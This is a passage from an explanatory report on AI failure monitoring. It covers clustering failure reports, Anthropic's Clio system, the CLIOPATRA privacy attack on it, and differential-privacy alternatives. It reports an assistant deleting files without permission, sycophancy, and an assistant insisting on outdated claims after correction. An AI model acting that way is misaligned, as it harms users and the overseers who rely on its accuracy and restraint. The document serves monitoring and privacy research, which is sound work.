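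Publicity makes this worse. Suppose the failure causes 20 of every 4,000 reports, and then a newspaper runs a story about assistants that refuse to be corrected. Readers learn to recognise the behaviour, and three times as many of those affected report it. The group grows to 60 reports and the ratio rises to about 3, although the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, calls this notoriety bias and notes that it particularly affects side effects that are already well known.

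A launch can have a similar effect. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes how reports on a drug tend to rise just after it goes on sale and then decline. If complaints about a new model likewise rise in the same proportion for every kind of failure, the PRR doesn't change, because the numerator and denominator of the share rise together. If people complain mainly about what is different, such as the model's tone, the PRR for tone goes up. Comparing a model's first month with the previous model's first month is fairer than comparing it with the previous model's last month. Only a random sample of conversations from both models can show whether a failure has become more common.

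### Many groups at once, and groups that change

A developer that watches hundreds of groups will see some grow by chance. Suppose it checks 500 groups every week, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty. About 25 groups will trigger the test each week even if nothing has changed.

Drug researchers handle this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* adds to the usual thresholds for the PRR. Each group gets a p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least that large if nothing had really changed. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a limit of 0.05 × i / 500, which is 0.0001 for the smallest and 0.001 for the tenth. It finds the largest p-value within its limit, then accepts that one and all the smaller ones. In the long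 run, this should keep false alarms to about 5% of the accepted changes. The example with 60 reports would pass easily, since its p-value is about 0.0000002.

Corrections of this kind don't help if a developer notices a group because it is growing and then uses the same reports to show that it is growing. The developer should define the group first, then use later reports to test whether it is growing.

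K-means may also give different clusters from a different starting position, and a new embedding model can rearrange all the groups. One result is what Microsoft's engineers call "failure shift". After a change to the sorting rules, an old bug seems to disappear and a new one seems to appear, and programmers waste time looking for the update that caused it.

One safeguard is to run the clustering several times, with different starting positions and different subsets of reports, and to trust only the groups whose members mostly stay together. For tracking failures over time, it is better to fix a list of categories with written definitions, sort each new report into it, and cluster only the reports that fit no category. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make a similar distinction between categories created for a single investigation and a fixed set used for comparisons. When a definition must change,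 the developer should also apply the new version to old reports. Microsoft kept six months of system crash data partly for this purpose.

### When a group deserves a new label

Too many labels recreate bucket spray, and too few hide new failures inside old categories. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* tells its sorting model to prefer an existing category and to create one only when none describes the mechanism at the right level of generality. That is a sensible default, but a developer also needs to know that the group is real and that the label will be useful. Four conditions seem reasonable:

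- No existing label explains what went wrong. "Stood by an outdated visa rule" does not need its own label if "stood by outdated information" exists.
- People who did not write the definition can apply it consistently, including to near misses.
- The reports come from several unconnected users, and more cases turn up in conversations that played no part in forming the group.
- The label would change what the developer does, because the failure has a different cause, needs a different remedy or belongs to a different team.

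Reviewers should also try a category's definition on conversations that went well. Stringham and colleagues give the example of "complex problem solving", which might cover many of a model's errors but also many of its correct answers, making it too broad to act on. A narrower definition, such as "repeated an outdated claim after the user corrected it", should match very few good conversations.

Microsoft's system decides whether to open a bug based on how the failure rate compares with others, whether it has changed and what kind of failure it is, with no fixed number of reports required. For an assistant, one confirmed case of encouraging self-harm in a way no label covers should be enough for a provisional label, while a new variety of spelling mistake can wait.

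A label also doesn't establish a cause. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* quotes a definition of a drug safety signal as information that makes a possible link likely enough "to justify verificatory action". In much the same way, a new category of failure gives investigators a reason to look further. They can count its cases and perhaps later build an evaluation from them, but they may still find that the category has two causes and needs splitting, or that it shares a cause with an older category.

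## Clio: analysing usage without reading each conversation

A developer has to study ordinary conversations to find the failures that users don't report, but people never meant to show most of these conversations to anyone. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to study conversations without having its staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Claude reads a sample of conversations while human analysts see only descriptions of large groups. The paper compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what people search for in aggregate without revealing any one person's searches.

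Clio is the best-documented system of its kind because the paper gives most of its prompts and names the models it used. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a notice on the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Most published material still uses the older name.

### From conversations to a map

An analyst starts with a sample of conversations and one or more *facets*, which are questions to answer about each conversation. Ordinary software can handle some facets, such as the number of messages. For the others, a model reads the conversation. The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, which answered in at most two sentences of English. It had instructions to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns, but to be specific about harmful requests, since a vague summary would be useless for monitoring.

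The facet determines whether Clio groups conversations by topic or by what went wrong. If the analyst asks only for the user's overall request, Clio will group the conversation about the boots with other shopping questions, and the grouping won't show the assistant's mistake.

Clio then turns each summary into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means, sometimes into many thousands of clusters. Anthropic does not disclose the exact number, because knowing it would help people work out how much coordinated abuse they could attempt before it formed its own cluster.

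Next, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from each cluster and, for contrast, the 50 closest summaries outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a name of no more than ten words. Working only from summaries prevents the model from revealing details they left out, but also from correcting their errors.

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in levels. It groups similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates and assigns every cluster to the category that fits best. It then renames each category to match the clusters it contains. Clio repeats this until a manageable number of categories remain. In one published example, a multiple-choice question about the American colonists went into a cluster of history and politics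 quizzes, then into a category for quizzes on all subjects, and finally into one for academic writing, research and education.

Analysts can explore the result as a tree or as a map on which similar clusters lie close together. They can also colour the clusters by another facet, such as language or the share of conversations in which Claude refused to help. If refusals were common in a cluster about chemistry homework, the analyst would have found a possible fault without knowing to look for it.

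When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million Claude.ai conversations from October 2024, the largest top-level category was web and mobile app development, at over 10% of conversations. Smaller clusters included dream interpretation and games of Dungeons & Dragons.

### The four privacy layers

Clio has four safeguards against revealing private information:

- When Claude summarises a conversation, it leaves out private details.
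- Clio discards any cluster that doesn't contain enough conversations from enough different accounts.
- When Claude describes a cluster, it again has instructions to leave out private details.
- A model reads the finished descriptions and removes every cluster whose description still contains private information.

Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks for help with a letter to a supplier she can't pay. The summary should omit the bakery's name. If the name slips through, the cluster's description should still omit it, because it has to cover many other conversations. If only the owner and her two employees have asked about the debt, the cluster will be too small to keep. The final check is meant to catch anything these steps miss.

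Anthropic counts information as private if it could identify a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. A description of something very sensitive can still pass the final privacy check. Under the instructions for that check, a description of a conversation about severe suicidal thoughts gets the best possible privacy score because it does not identify anyone.

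None of these safeguards comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Differential privacy* would provide one by limiting how much any one person's data can change what is published. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to descriptions written in ordinary language, so they relied on testing instead.

### What the tests show

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 subjects. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did about equally well in every language. On a similar set of harmful conversations, accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to engage with harmful material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

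The result shows that the summaries and clusters preserve enough information to recover broad subjects. It doesn't show that Clio can discover a subject nobody has named, because the researchers supplied the list of 20. When Clio created its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The test also used subjects that were all about equally common, and conversations written by Claude are probably tidier than real ones. The researchers didn't test whether Clio can recognise a mistake by the assistant.

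People also checked some of Clio's work on real conversations and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out some of the user's requests in a long conversation. They also found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

In the privacy test, a model scored how easily someone could be identified from the text at each stage, using a sample of 5,000 conversations. (The paper's list of runs gives the sample as 25,000 and does not explain the difference.) About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, as did about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The scoring model correctly classified 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

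Finding no private descriptions is encouraging, but there were far fewer descriptions than conversations. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, a sample of 5,000 would produce about 50 descriptions. Even if 6% of Clio's descriptions leaked private information, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of finding no leaks in 50. With 25,000 conversations and 250 descriptions, a leak rate of about 1.2% would have the same chance of going unseen. Clio's final check also uses a model with the same kind of instructions as the test, so any type of private detail that the model fails to recognise could get past both.

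Running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost about $48.81, including $45 for reading and summarising them. A person would need more than 8,300 hours to read that many at five minutes each. The cost estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes short conversations and only one facet that requires a model. A second such facet could nearly double the cost. The estimate also leaves out the wages of the people who interpret the results, but it shows that a developer can afford to have software read very large samples.

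### Research and abuse investigation

Anthropic applies Clio's privacy layers in full only when it uses Clio for research or to study how people use its products. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that it uses "a different version of Clio" for safety work, and that staff can link the results to individual accounts. Safety runs omit the minimum group sizes and the final check on descriptions.

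| | Research | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of accounts and conversations in a cluster | Yes | No |
| Final check removes identifying descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results can lead back to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Analysts, and sometimes outside researchers or the public | A small number of authorised staff |
| Conversations covered in 2024 | Claude.ai Free and Pro | The same, plus some traffic from Anthropic's API |

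The research safeguards would block many abuse investigations. A ring of eight accounts might be too small to form a permitted cluster, and the final check might remove the name of the website they were promoting, which an investigator needs. Without those safeguards, users' privacy depends on Anthropic's limits on who may see the results. The finding that no cluster description contained private information does not cover safety runs.

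In research mode, a developer can learn from Clio that a problem exists and roughly what it looks like, but nobody can open the conversations to find out more. In safety mode, Clio helps authorised staff decide which accounts and conversations to review. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that when a research run turns up apparent violations of its rules, it passes the grouped results to its Safeguards team. Those results contain no conversations, so the team would have to investigate separately to find the people responsible.

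### Finding coordinated abuse

In September 2024, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. A request for keywords is ordinary, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that checked each conversation separately would have found nothing to flag. Staff investigated the accounts, found an automated network producing spam, and removed it.

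In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed them because they were acting together, and noted that it generally does not ban people for a single violation of this kind. Staff also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude. Several of these groups of accounts varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still clustered them because the meaning was similar.

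Anthropic also runs Clio when it is especially unsure how people will use Claude. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Staff had tested it for foreseeable risks, then used Clio after the launch to look for others. They grouped conversations in which Claude was operating a computer and used the results to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts.

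Before the 2024 US elections, a model first checked whether each conversation related, even loosely, to American politics or voting. Clio grouped the ones that did, and staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led to further Clio runs, limited reading of conversations and some bans, mostly for writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited. The paper doesn't say whether either exercise found an entirely new kind of harm, so these cases are better evidence that Clio helps enforce known rules than that it discovers unknown dangers.

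Clio analyses usage across many users, so it can miss harm that becomes clear only from one person's activity over time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a companion system for detecting such harm. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises hundreds of those summaries together, usually all from the same user. One click on a website might be software testing or part of a fraud against advertisers, and a long series of clicks may show which. The final summary cites particular interactions, which a reviewer reads before deciding whether to act.

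This system's instructions list known harms but also ask the model to flag anything else plainly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list had not covered. In a check by Anthropic staff, 96% of the summaries of single interactions were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough. The staff also found the summaries of a user's overall activity reliable but gave no comparable figures.

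Anthropic has since used both systems together. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator who ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for paying clients. Claude wrote the accounts' posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of their posts went viral. Anthropic credits Clio, the companion system and its classifiers with helping it find and ban this operator and several others, but does not say how much each contributed.

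### Checking the classifiers

Clio can also show where a developer's classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each of 500,000 random conversations was, from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (in need of immediate review). For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which is fairly close agreement but leaves about half of the variation between clusters unexplained (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

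The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the useful ones. If the classifiers flagged many conversations that the model considered harmless, they were probably raising false alarms. These clusters included:

- people asking for advice on their own CVs, perhaps because the personal details resembled an attempt to track somebody;
- programming questions related to security or networks;
- combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters;
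- help with choosing a profile picture.

The opposite pattern suggested that the classifiers were missing conversations they should have flagged. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about role-play with sensitive themes and no limits. Claude may still have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

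This comparison treats the model's rating as the correct answer. The researchers had some reason to do so, since the model's ratings of 200 conversations correlated at 0.84 with human reviewers' ratings. But the safety system had already flagged half of those conversations, and a mix of harmless and harmful cases makes a high correlation easier to achieve than in ordinary traffic. A disagreement is therefore a reason for someone to look more closely. The D&D statistics are obviously harmless, but people could reasonably disagree about some of the fiction.

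The method also can't detect a mistake that the model and the classifiers share. If both label a coded threat as harmless, the cluster will appear harmless on both measures. Averages can hide errors too, because a few dangerous conversations barely change the average of a large, mostly harmless cluster.

### Studying the assistant's behaviour

Most of Anthropic's early safety work with Clio was aimed at finding people who misused Claude, but Anthropic also uses Clio to study how Claude behaves. In one Anthropic study of coaching and counselling conversations, Claude resisted the user's requests less than 10% of the time, usually for safety reasons. This figure is hard to interpret alone, since it could mean that most requests were reasonable or that Claude was too agreeable.

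Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which found sycophancy in a quarter of conversations about relationships, also looked for the cause. People disagreed with Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where the user disagreed with it and 9% of those where the user did not. Anthropic identified ways people put pressure on Claude and used them to write artificial scenarios for training later models.

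The researchers checked the automatic grader on some of the conversations that people had shared through the feedback button. They also used Clio to find shared conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic, and tested how newer models would continue them. These were real examples that the researchers had permission to use, and they didn't use thumbs ratings as the reward. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, but Anthropic cautions that many things changed between the models and that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

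### Why rare failures disappear

If a failure occurs in 1 in 50,000 conversations, a sample of one million would contain about 20 cases. If the minimum cluster size were 50 (Anthropic has not published the real figure), Clio would discard those cases even if it had put them all in one cluster.

A larger sample would help. With 2.5 million conversations, the developer could expect 50 cases, but the chance of getting at least that many would be only about even. For a 95% chance, it would need about 3.1 million conversations, which would cost roughly $1,500 on the 2024 estimate. The developer could afford this, but the calculation assumes that every case comes from a different person and ends up in the same cluster. K-means might instead scatter the cases among larger clusters on similar subjects, and the descriptions of those clusters would never mention the failure.

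Filtering the conversations first, as Anthropic did before the elections, makes it more likely that similar cases will be grouped together. It doesn't increase the number of cases in the sample, so 20 would still be too few. The developer also has to know what to look for, which isn't possible with a wholly unexpected failure.

Stronger privacy protection makes the problem worse. Anthropic decided to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies after outside researchers audited the data it planned to release. If the minimum in the example rose from 50 to 200, the developer would need about 10 million conversations just to expect enough cases.

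Safety runs don't apply the minimum, but the clustering can still hide a small group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To find one, the developer still depends on a classifier, a user report or a reviewer who happens to read the conversation.

### Labels that make things sound worse

A developer needs to take particular care when using Clio to look for the assistant's mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures come from facets about a conversation's topic. The original tests did not cover facets that ask Claude to judge an assistant's behaviour or a user's feelings. The 94% result therefore does not show how far a developer can trust a cluster called "stood by outdated information".

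According to the appendix, Claude will also answer a question when the conversation gives no basis for an answer. If a facet is "What did the assistant do wrong?", Claude will find a fault in every conversation, including the good ones. Under Clio's instructions, Claude then favours cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without reservations "overconfidence". This bias helps staff notice real problems, but it makes the clusters a poor measure of how common those problems are.

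Anthropic recommends giving Claude the option of answering "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations before clustering them. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, much as Sharma, McCain and colleagues graded disempowerment potential on four levels. Clusters can then show what kinds of conversation each category contains. Cluster sizes are unreliable because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, but about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

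Small changes in the wording of a facet can also produce misleading results. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran studies designed by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers by reading the conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic's own teams revise their questions over several weeks, but they also have trouble spotting errors when they can't read the conversations.

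Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Claude may miss sarcasm, slang or a reference to recent news. It can't infer a user's intent with certainty, especially if the user spreads a harmful task over several requests to different models. Clio has no data on what people do after the conversation, and its findings on Claude.ai may not hold for other assistants. Clio also can't prove that a problem is absent, because an error at any stage or a deliberate attempt to evade Clio could hide it.

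For these reasons, Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not automatically ban or restrict accounts based on Clio's clusters alone. If a suspicious cluster contains 1,000 conversations, each from a different account, and 3% of them don't belong there, banning every account would punish about 30 people whose conversations had nothing to do with the abuse. The others might not deserve a ban either, because a cluster's name can make its typical conversation sound worse than it was. Authorised staff investigate the accounts before deciding whether to ban or restrict them.

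## How well usage analysis protects privacy

Three of Clio's four privacy layers rely on a language model to recognise what is private, so a detail that gets past one of them may get past the others. If each layer missed a tenth of private details and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1 in 10,000 would get through, but related mistakes could let through more. Privacy researchers call such protections *heuristic*, meaning that they may work well in practice but nobody can prove how much they might reveal. A *formal* guarantee is a proof about the whole procedure that holds whatever an attacker already knows.

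### What differential privacy guarantees

Readers can sometimes infer what is in a small group even when the software hides it. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. The software suppresses the high-frustration category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Adding random noise to the published counts would make this deduction unreliable.

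*Differential privacy* sets a limit on what anyone can learn from the results about a single conversation. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, define it by comparing two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For every such pair and every set of possible results S, the analysis M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is the small chance allowed for the limit to fail, such as 1 in 100,000.

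If ε is 1 and δ is 0, adding one conversation can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. Suppose a man's neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the data include a conversation about the man's bankruptcy. After reading the results, the neighbour can rationally raise that estimate to at most 23%, even if he has seen every other conversation in the data.

Values of ε add up across analyses, so two analyses of the same conversations with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 2. They also add up across a person's conversations, so a guarantee of 0.04 per conversation weakens to 1 for someone with 25 conversations.

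### An attack on a copy of Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat all of Clio's layers at once. They built a local copy from the published description, rather than attacking Anthropic's live system, and ran it on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. They then added, one at a time, 100 synthetic conversations in which a person described a medical problem. The attacker tried to learn that person's disease from the cluster descriptions.

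The attacker had considerable advantages. He knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of diseases the target might have. He also knew how the system worked, could add conversations of his own to the data, and could read the resulting descriptions. The target's conversation was always in the data.

In the version of the attack that answered only when it had found a match, with Qwen models running the copy of Clio, the attacker named a disease for 65 of the 100 people and was correct about 98% of the time. With Claude models, which Clio was designed for, the attacker named a disease for 17 people and was correct every time. A language model that guessed every person's disease from the known facts alone was correct for 22 of the 100.

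The attack found fewer people as the data grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it produced an answer for 26% of people when the data contained 1,000 other conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. All the answers at the largest size were still correct. Clio normally analyses larger samples than this, so the 65% figure is a poor estimate of the risk to a Claude user. But even a 2% success rate matters to the people exposed, especially if the attacker can tell which answers are correct.

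The main tests left out Clio's final check, in which a model looks for private information in the finished descriptions. The researchers ran this check separately on 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it rejected none. More than half received the best possible privacy score, partly because they contained no names. A stranger may not be able to identify a patient from a description of their age, gender and illness, but someone who already knows most of those facts can learn the rest.

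The researchers reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic commented on how feasible such an attack would be, acknowledged the general risk, and described changes it was considering, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these will be enough without a formal guarantee, since filters make mistakes and an attacker can disguise what he is doing. (One of them, Peter Kairouz of Google, also worked on Urania, which offers such a guarantee.)

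### Anthropic's pilot and the outside audit

In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers use Clio's results for their own studies. A Stanford group studied how people work with Claude and where the collaboration breaks down, an Oxford group studied how people feel while using it, and METR studied how much time coding agents save. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

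Each group's study used a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from Claude.ai, and METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None came from business or API customers. The researchers wrote the questions that Claude answered about each conversation, but they received only cluster descriptions, counts and tallies of multiple-choice answers, never the conversations themselves.

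Anthropic's staff first read every open-ended cluster and edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. They withheld a cluster about misuse only if it described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic could also review the researchers' work for privacy, confidential information and accuracy, but could not stop them from publishing unwelcome findings.

Anthropic then asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify people from the clusters. They had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and a *threat model*, a document describing which attackers and harms the system should guard against. In the version Anthropic later published, the attacker is a competent outsider who has read everything released about the study, understands how Clio works, and can use public records and the best available AI models. The attacker succeeds if they link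 an identifiable person to a conversation, learn something sensitive about that person, or expose a small group or an organisation's private plans.

The specialists identified nobody and found no breach of the threat model. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach because the link revealed nothing about any particular user.

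### How the audit and the attack can both be right

The Imperial team tried to trace finished results back to people, whereas the attacker in the CLIOPATRA study interferes before the analysis runs and targets someone he already knows something about. Results may therefore identify nobody even though a determined attacker could have made the same system expose someone.

Anthropic considers planted conversations in its threat model but calls the attack "far out of proportion to the reward". The company publishes the sampling dates only after a study, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a suitable cluster, and get past automated and human review.

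Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this argument, because a dishonest researcher, or someone who knows one, might know the question in advance and could read the published results. They think Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, and they cite Anthropic's own reports of malicious groups using Claude on a large scale. Anthropic considers the risk that a dishonest researcher might design a harmful study, but not the risk that the researcher might also plant conversations.

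Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, the target's conversation would usually not be in the data, so a 17% success rate would fall to about 1 in 6,000. The attacker would also have to plant about 1,000 conversations to get one into the sample. But a developer that analyses nearly all of its traffic to find rare failures gives up most of this protection.

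### Urania and the detail it loses

Google's Urania groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise before any information reaches the published results. A model summarises each conversation, and a noisy version of k-means finds the cluster centres. Urania adds noise to each cluster's size and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of the conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the cluster's description using only the most common keywords. This model never sees a conversation or a summary, so it cannot repeat a private detail from one even if it fails to follow its instructions.

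Liu, Cohen and colleagues ran Urania on public chats from LMSYS and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio were also found by Urania. The budgets in the table are totals for all stages of the process.

| Total privacy budget (ε) | Topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at a privacy budget of 17 to about 300 at a budget of 5. Even 5 is a weak guarantee, since it allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely. A language model preferred Urania's remaining descriptions to the copy's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although it gave both sets very low marks.

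When the privacy budget fell from 17 to 14, Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic coverage. The researchers suspect that the noisy clustering leaves out certain types of conversation, but they could not tell which.

Urania resisted the CLIOPATRA attack better than Clio did. With Claude models, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time at a privacy budget of 25 and 65% of the time at a budget of 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at such high budgets, but the noise still helped because it sometimes put the wrong disease in a description.

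Newer methods lose less detail. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, tested several systems on 10,000 synthetic chats with an ε of 1. In reports based on Urania's output, 65% of the statements were correct, but the reports contained only 18% of the findings they should have. SHIP found far more, but it is designed to answer questions chosen in advance, and the test measured how well systems did that. It also uses a language model to suggest categories that the private search may have missed. This can restore expected categories but is unlikely to help with a failure nobody has imagined.

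*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids clustering embeddings. Its system gives a language model the common keywords, with noisy counts, and has it propose topics. As the privacy budget shrinks, the topics become broader rather than nonsensical. If no keywords remain, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so a developer could get a sensible-looking list of failures that contains no information from its users.

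With enough data, an analysis with a small privacy budget can still find common uses. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026). They obtained about 800 clusters, on subjects such as floor plans and restaurant menus, with a total privacy budget of at most 0.04 per conversation. They treat the results as approximate because nobody could read the conversations to check the labels.

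That study would have been a poor way to find Gemini's mistakes. It recorded what users asked for but not what Gemini produced, and it set aside conversations that fitted none of its main categories. Those conversations could easily have included a new kind of failure.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft analyse usage

OpenAI has mostly sorted conversations into categories chosen in advance. In its large study of ChatGPT use, according to Annamalai and colleagues, software removes personal details and then five classifiers label each conversation. OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Fixed labels can't repeat details from someone's conversation, so they give an attacker fewer opportunities than Clio's free-form descriptions do. But a failure that has no label will not appear in the results.

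*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) combines both approaches by sorting user-donated conversations into OpenAI's 24 published topics, then separately clustering them to look for other topics.

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers ran automatic classifiers on the conversations of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and linked the results to those users' survey answers. Nobody read the conversations, but the analysis followed individual users, so researchers could compare what happened in people's conversations with how they said they felt, which is impossible with anonymous clusters.

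Microsoft's study of health conversations with its Copilot assistant used a method closer to Clio's. According to Annamalai and colleagues, software removed personal details, and a model then summarised the conversations without repeating users' words, grouped them and named the groups. They argue that OpenAI's and Microsoft's systems are also open to attack in principle, but did not test either one.

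A developer can also limit what its own staff see. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that processes encrypted data inside secure hardware and releases only differentially private results. Outsiders can check which software can access the data. One of the system's stated purposes is to help developers find common failures.

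### Why rare failures disappear first

Any method that satisfies differential privacy is unlikely to reveal a very small group of conversations, because its output would then depend too much on those few conversations. Suppose a system has a privacy budget (ε) of 0.04, with δ set to 0, and a 0.1% chance of reporting a particular failure when no conversation contains it. If 20 conversations contain the failure, the chance of a report can rise by a factor of at most e^(20 × 0.04), or about 2.2, to about 0.2%. With these settings, any method would need at least 156 such conversations to have an even chance of reporting the failure.

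A larger budget relaxes this limit, but practical methods still need a safety margin. SHIP's private search keeps a category only if its noisy count exceeds

τ = 1 + σz

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z is chosen so that normally distributed noise exceeds zσ with probability δ. If σ is 10 and δ is 1 in 100,000, the threshold is about 44. A failure with 60 cases would pass about 95% of the time, while one with 20 would pass about 1% of the time. Splitting the budget between more questions, or between broad categories and finer ones, increases the noise and raises the threshold.

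Like Clio's minimum group sizes, these thresholds hide the smallest groups first, which may include the most harmful failures. If an assistant gives 5,000 people badly formatted tables and tells 12 people to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, private analysis will probably show the tables and miss the doses. Collecting ten times as many conversations would help because the noise in a count does not grow with the data, but more people could be hurt while the cases accumulate. A classifier's flag or a user's report could reveal the dangerous advice sooner.

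## From a discovered failure to a tested fix

After naming a new kind of failure, a developer still has to find out what triggers it, how often it happens and which change would stop it. Standing by outdated information after a correction is a useful example because it has happened in practice. Sheahan describes a ChatGPT user who had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. The assistant relied on outdated sources and named a different earthquake. The user questioned this several times, and each time the assistant insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area.

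### Reproducing the failure

An investigator first tries to reproduce the failure. She cuts the reported conversation off just before the bad reply and has the model generate the next reply many times, since it can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a test built from internal programming sessions in which Claude had acted destructively, for example by deleting files without permission. Staff cut each session off just before the destructive act and had the model choose its next action again. Even from these starting points, it acted destructively less than half the time, so a single attempt is a poor test. If a failure recurs 30% of the time, one attempt will miss it 70% of the time, but ten attempts will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

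The investigator then changes one detail at a time. If the assistant gives the right returns period for the boots when its search finds the shop's current page, the search tool is part of the problem. If it has the current page and still repeats "thirty days" after the user objects, its failure to correct itself is a separate fault.

### Writing a definition

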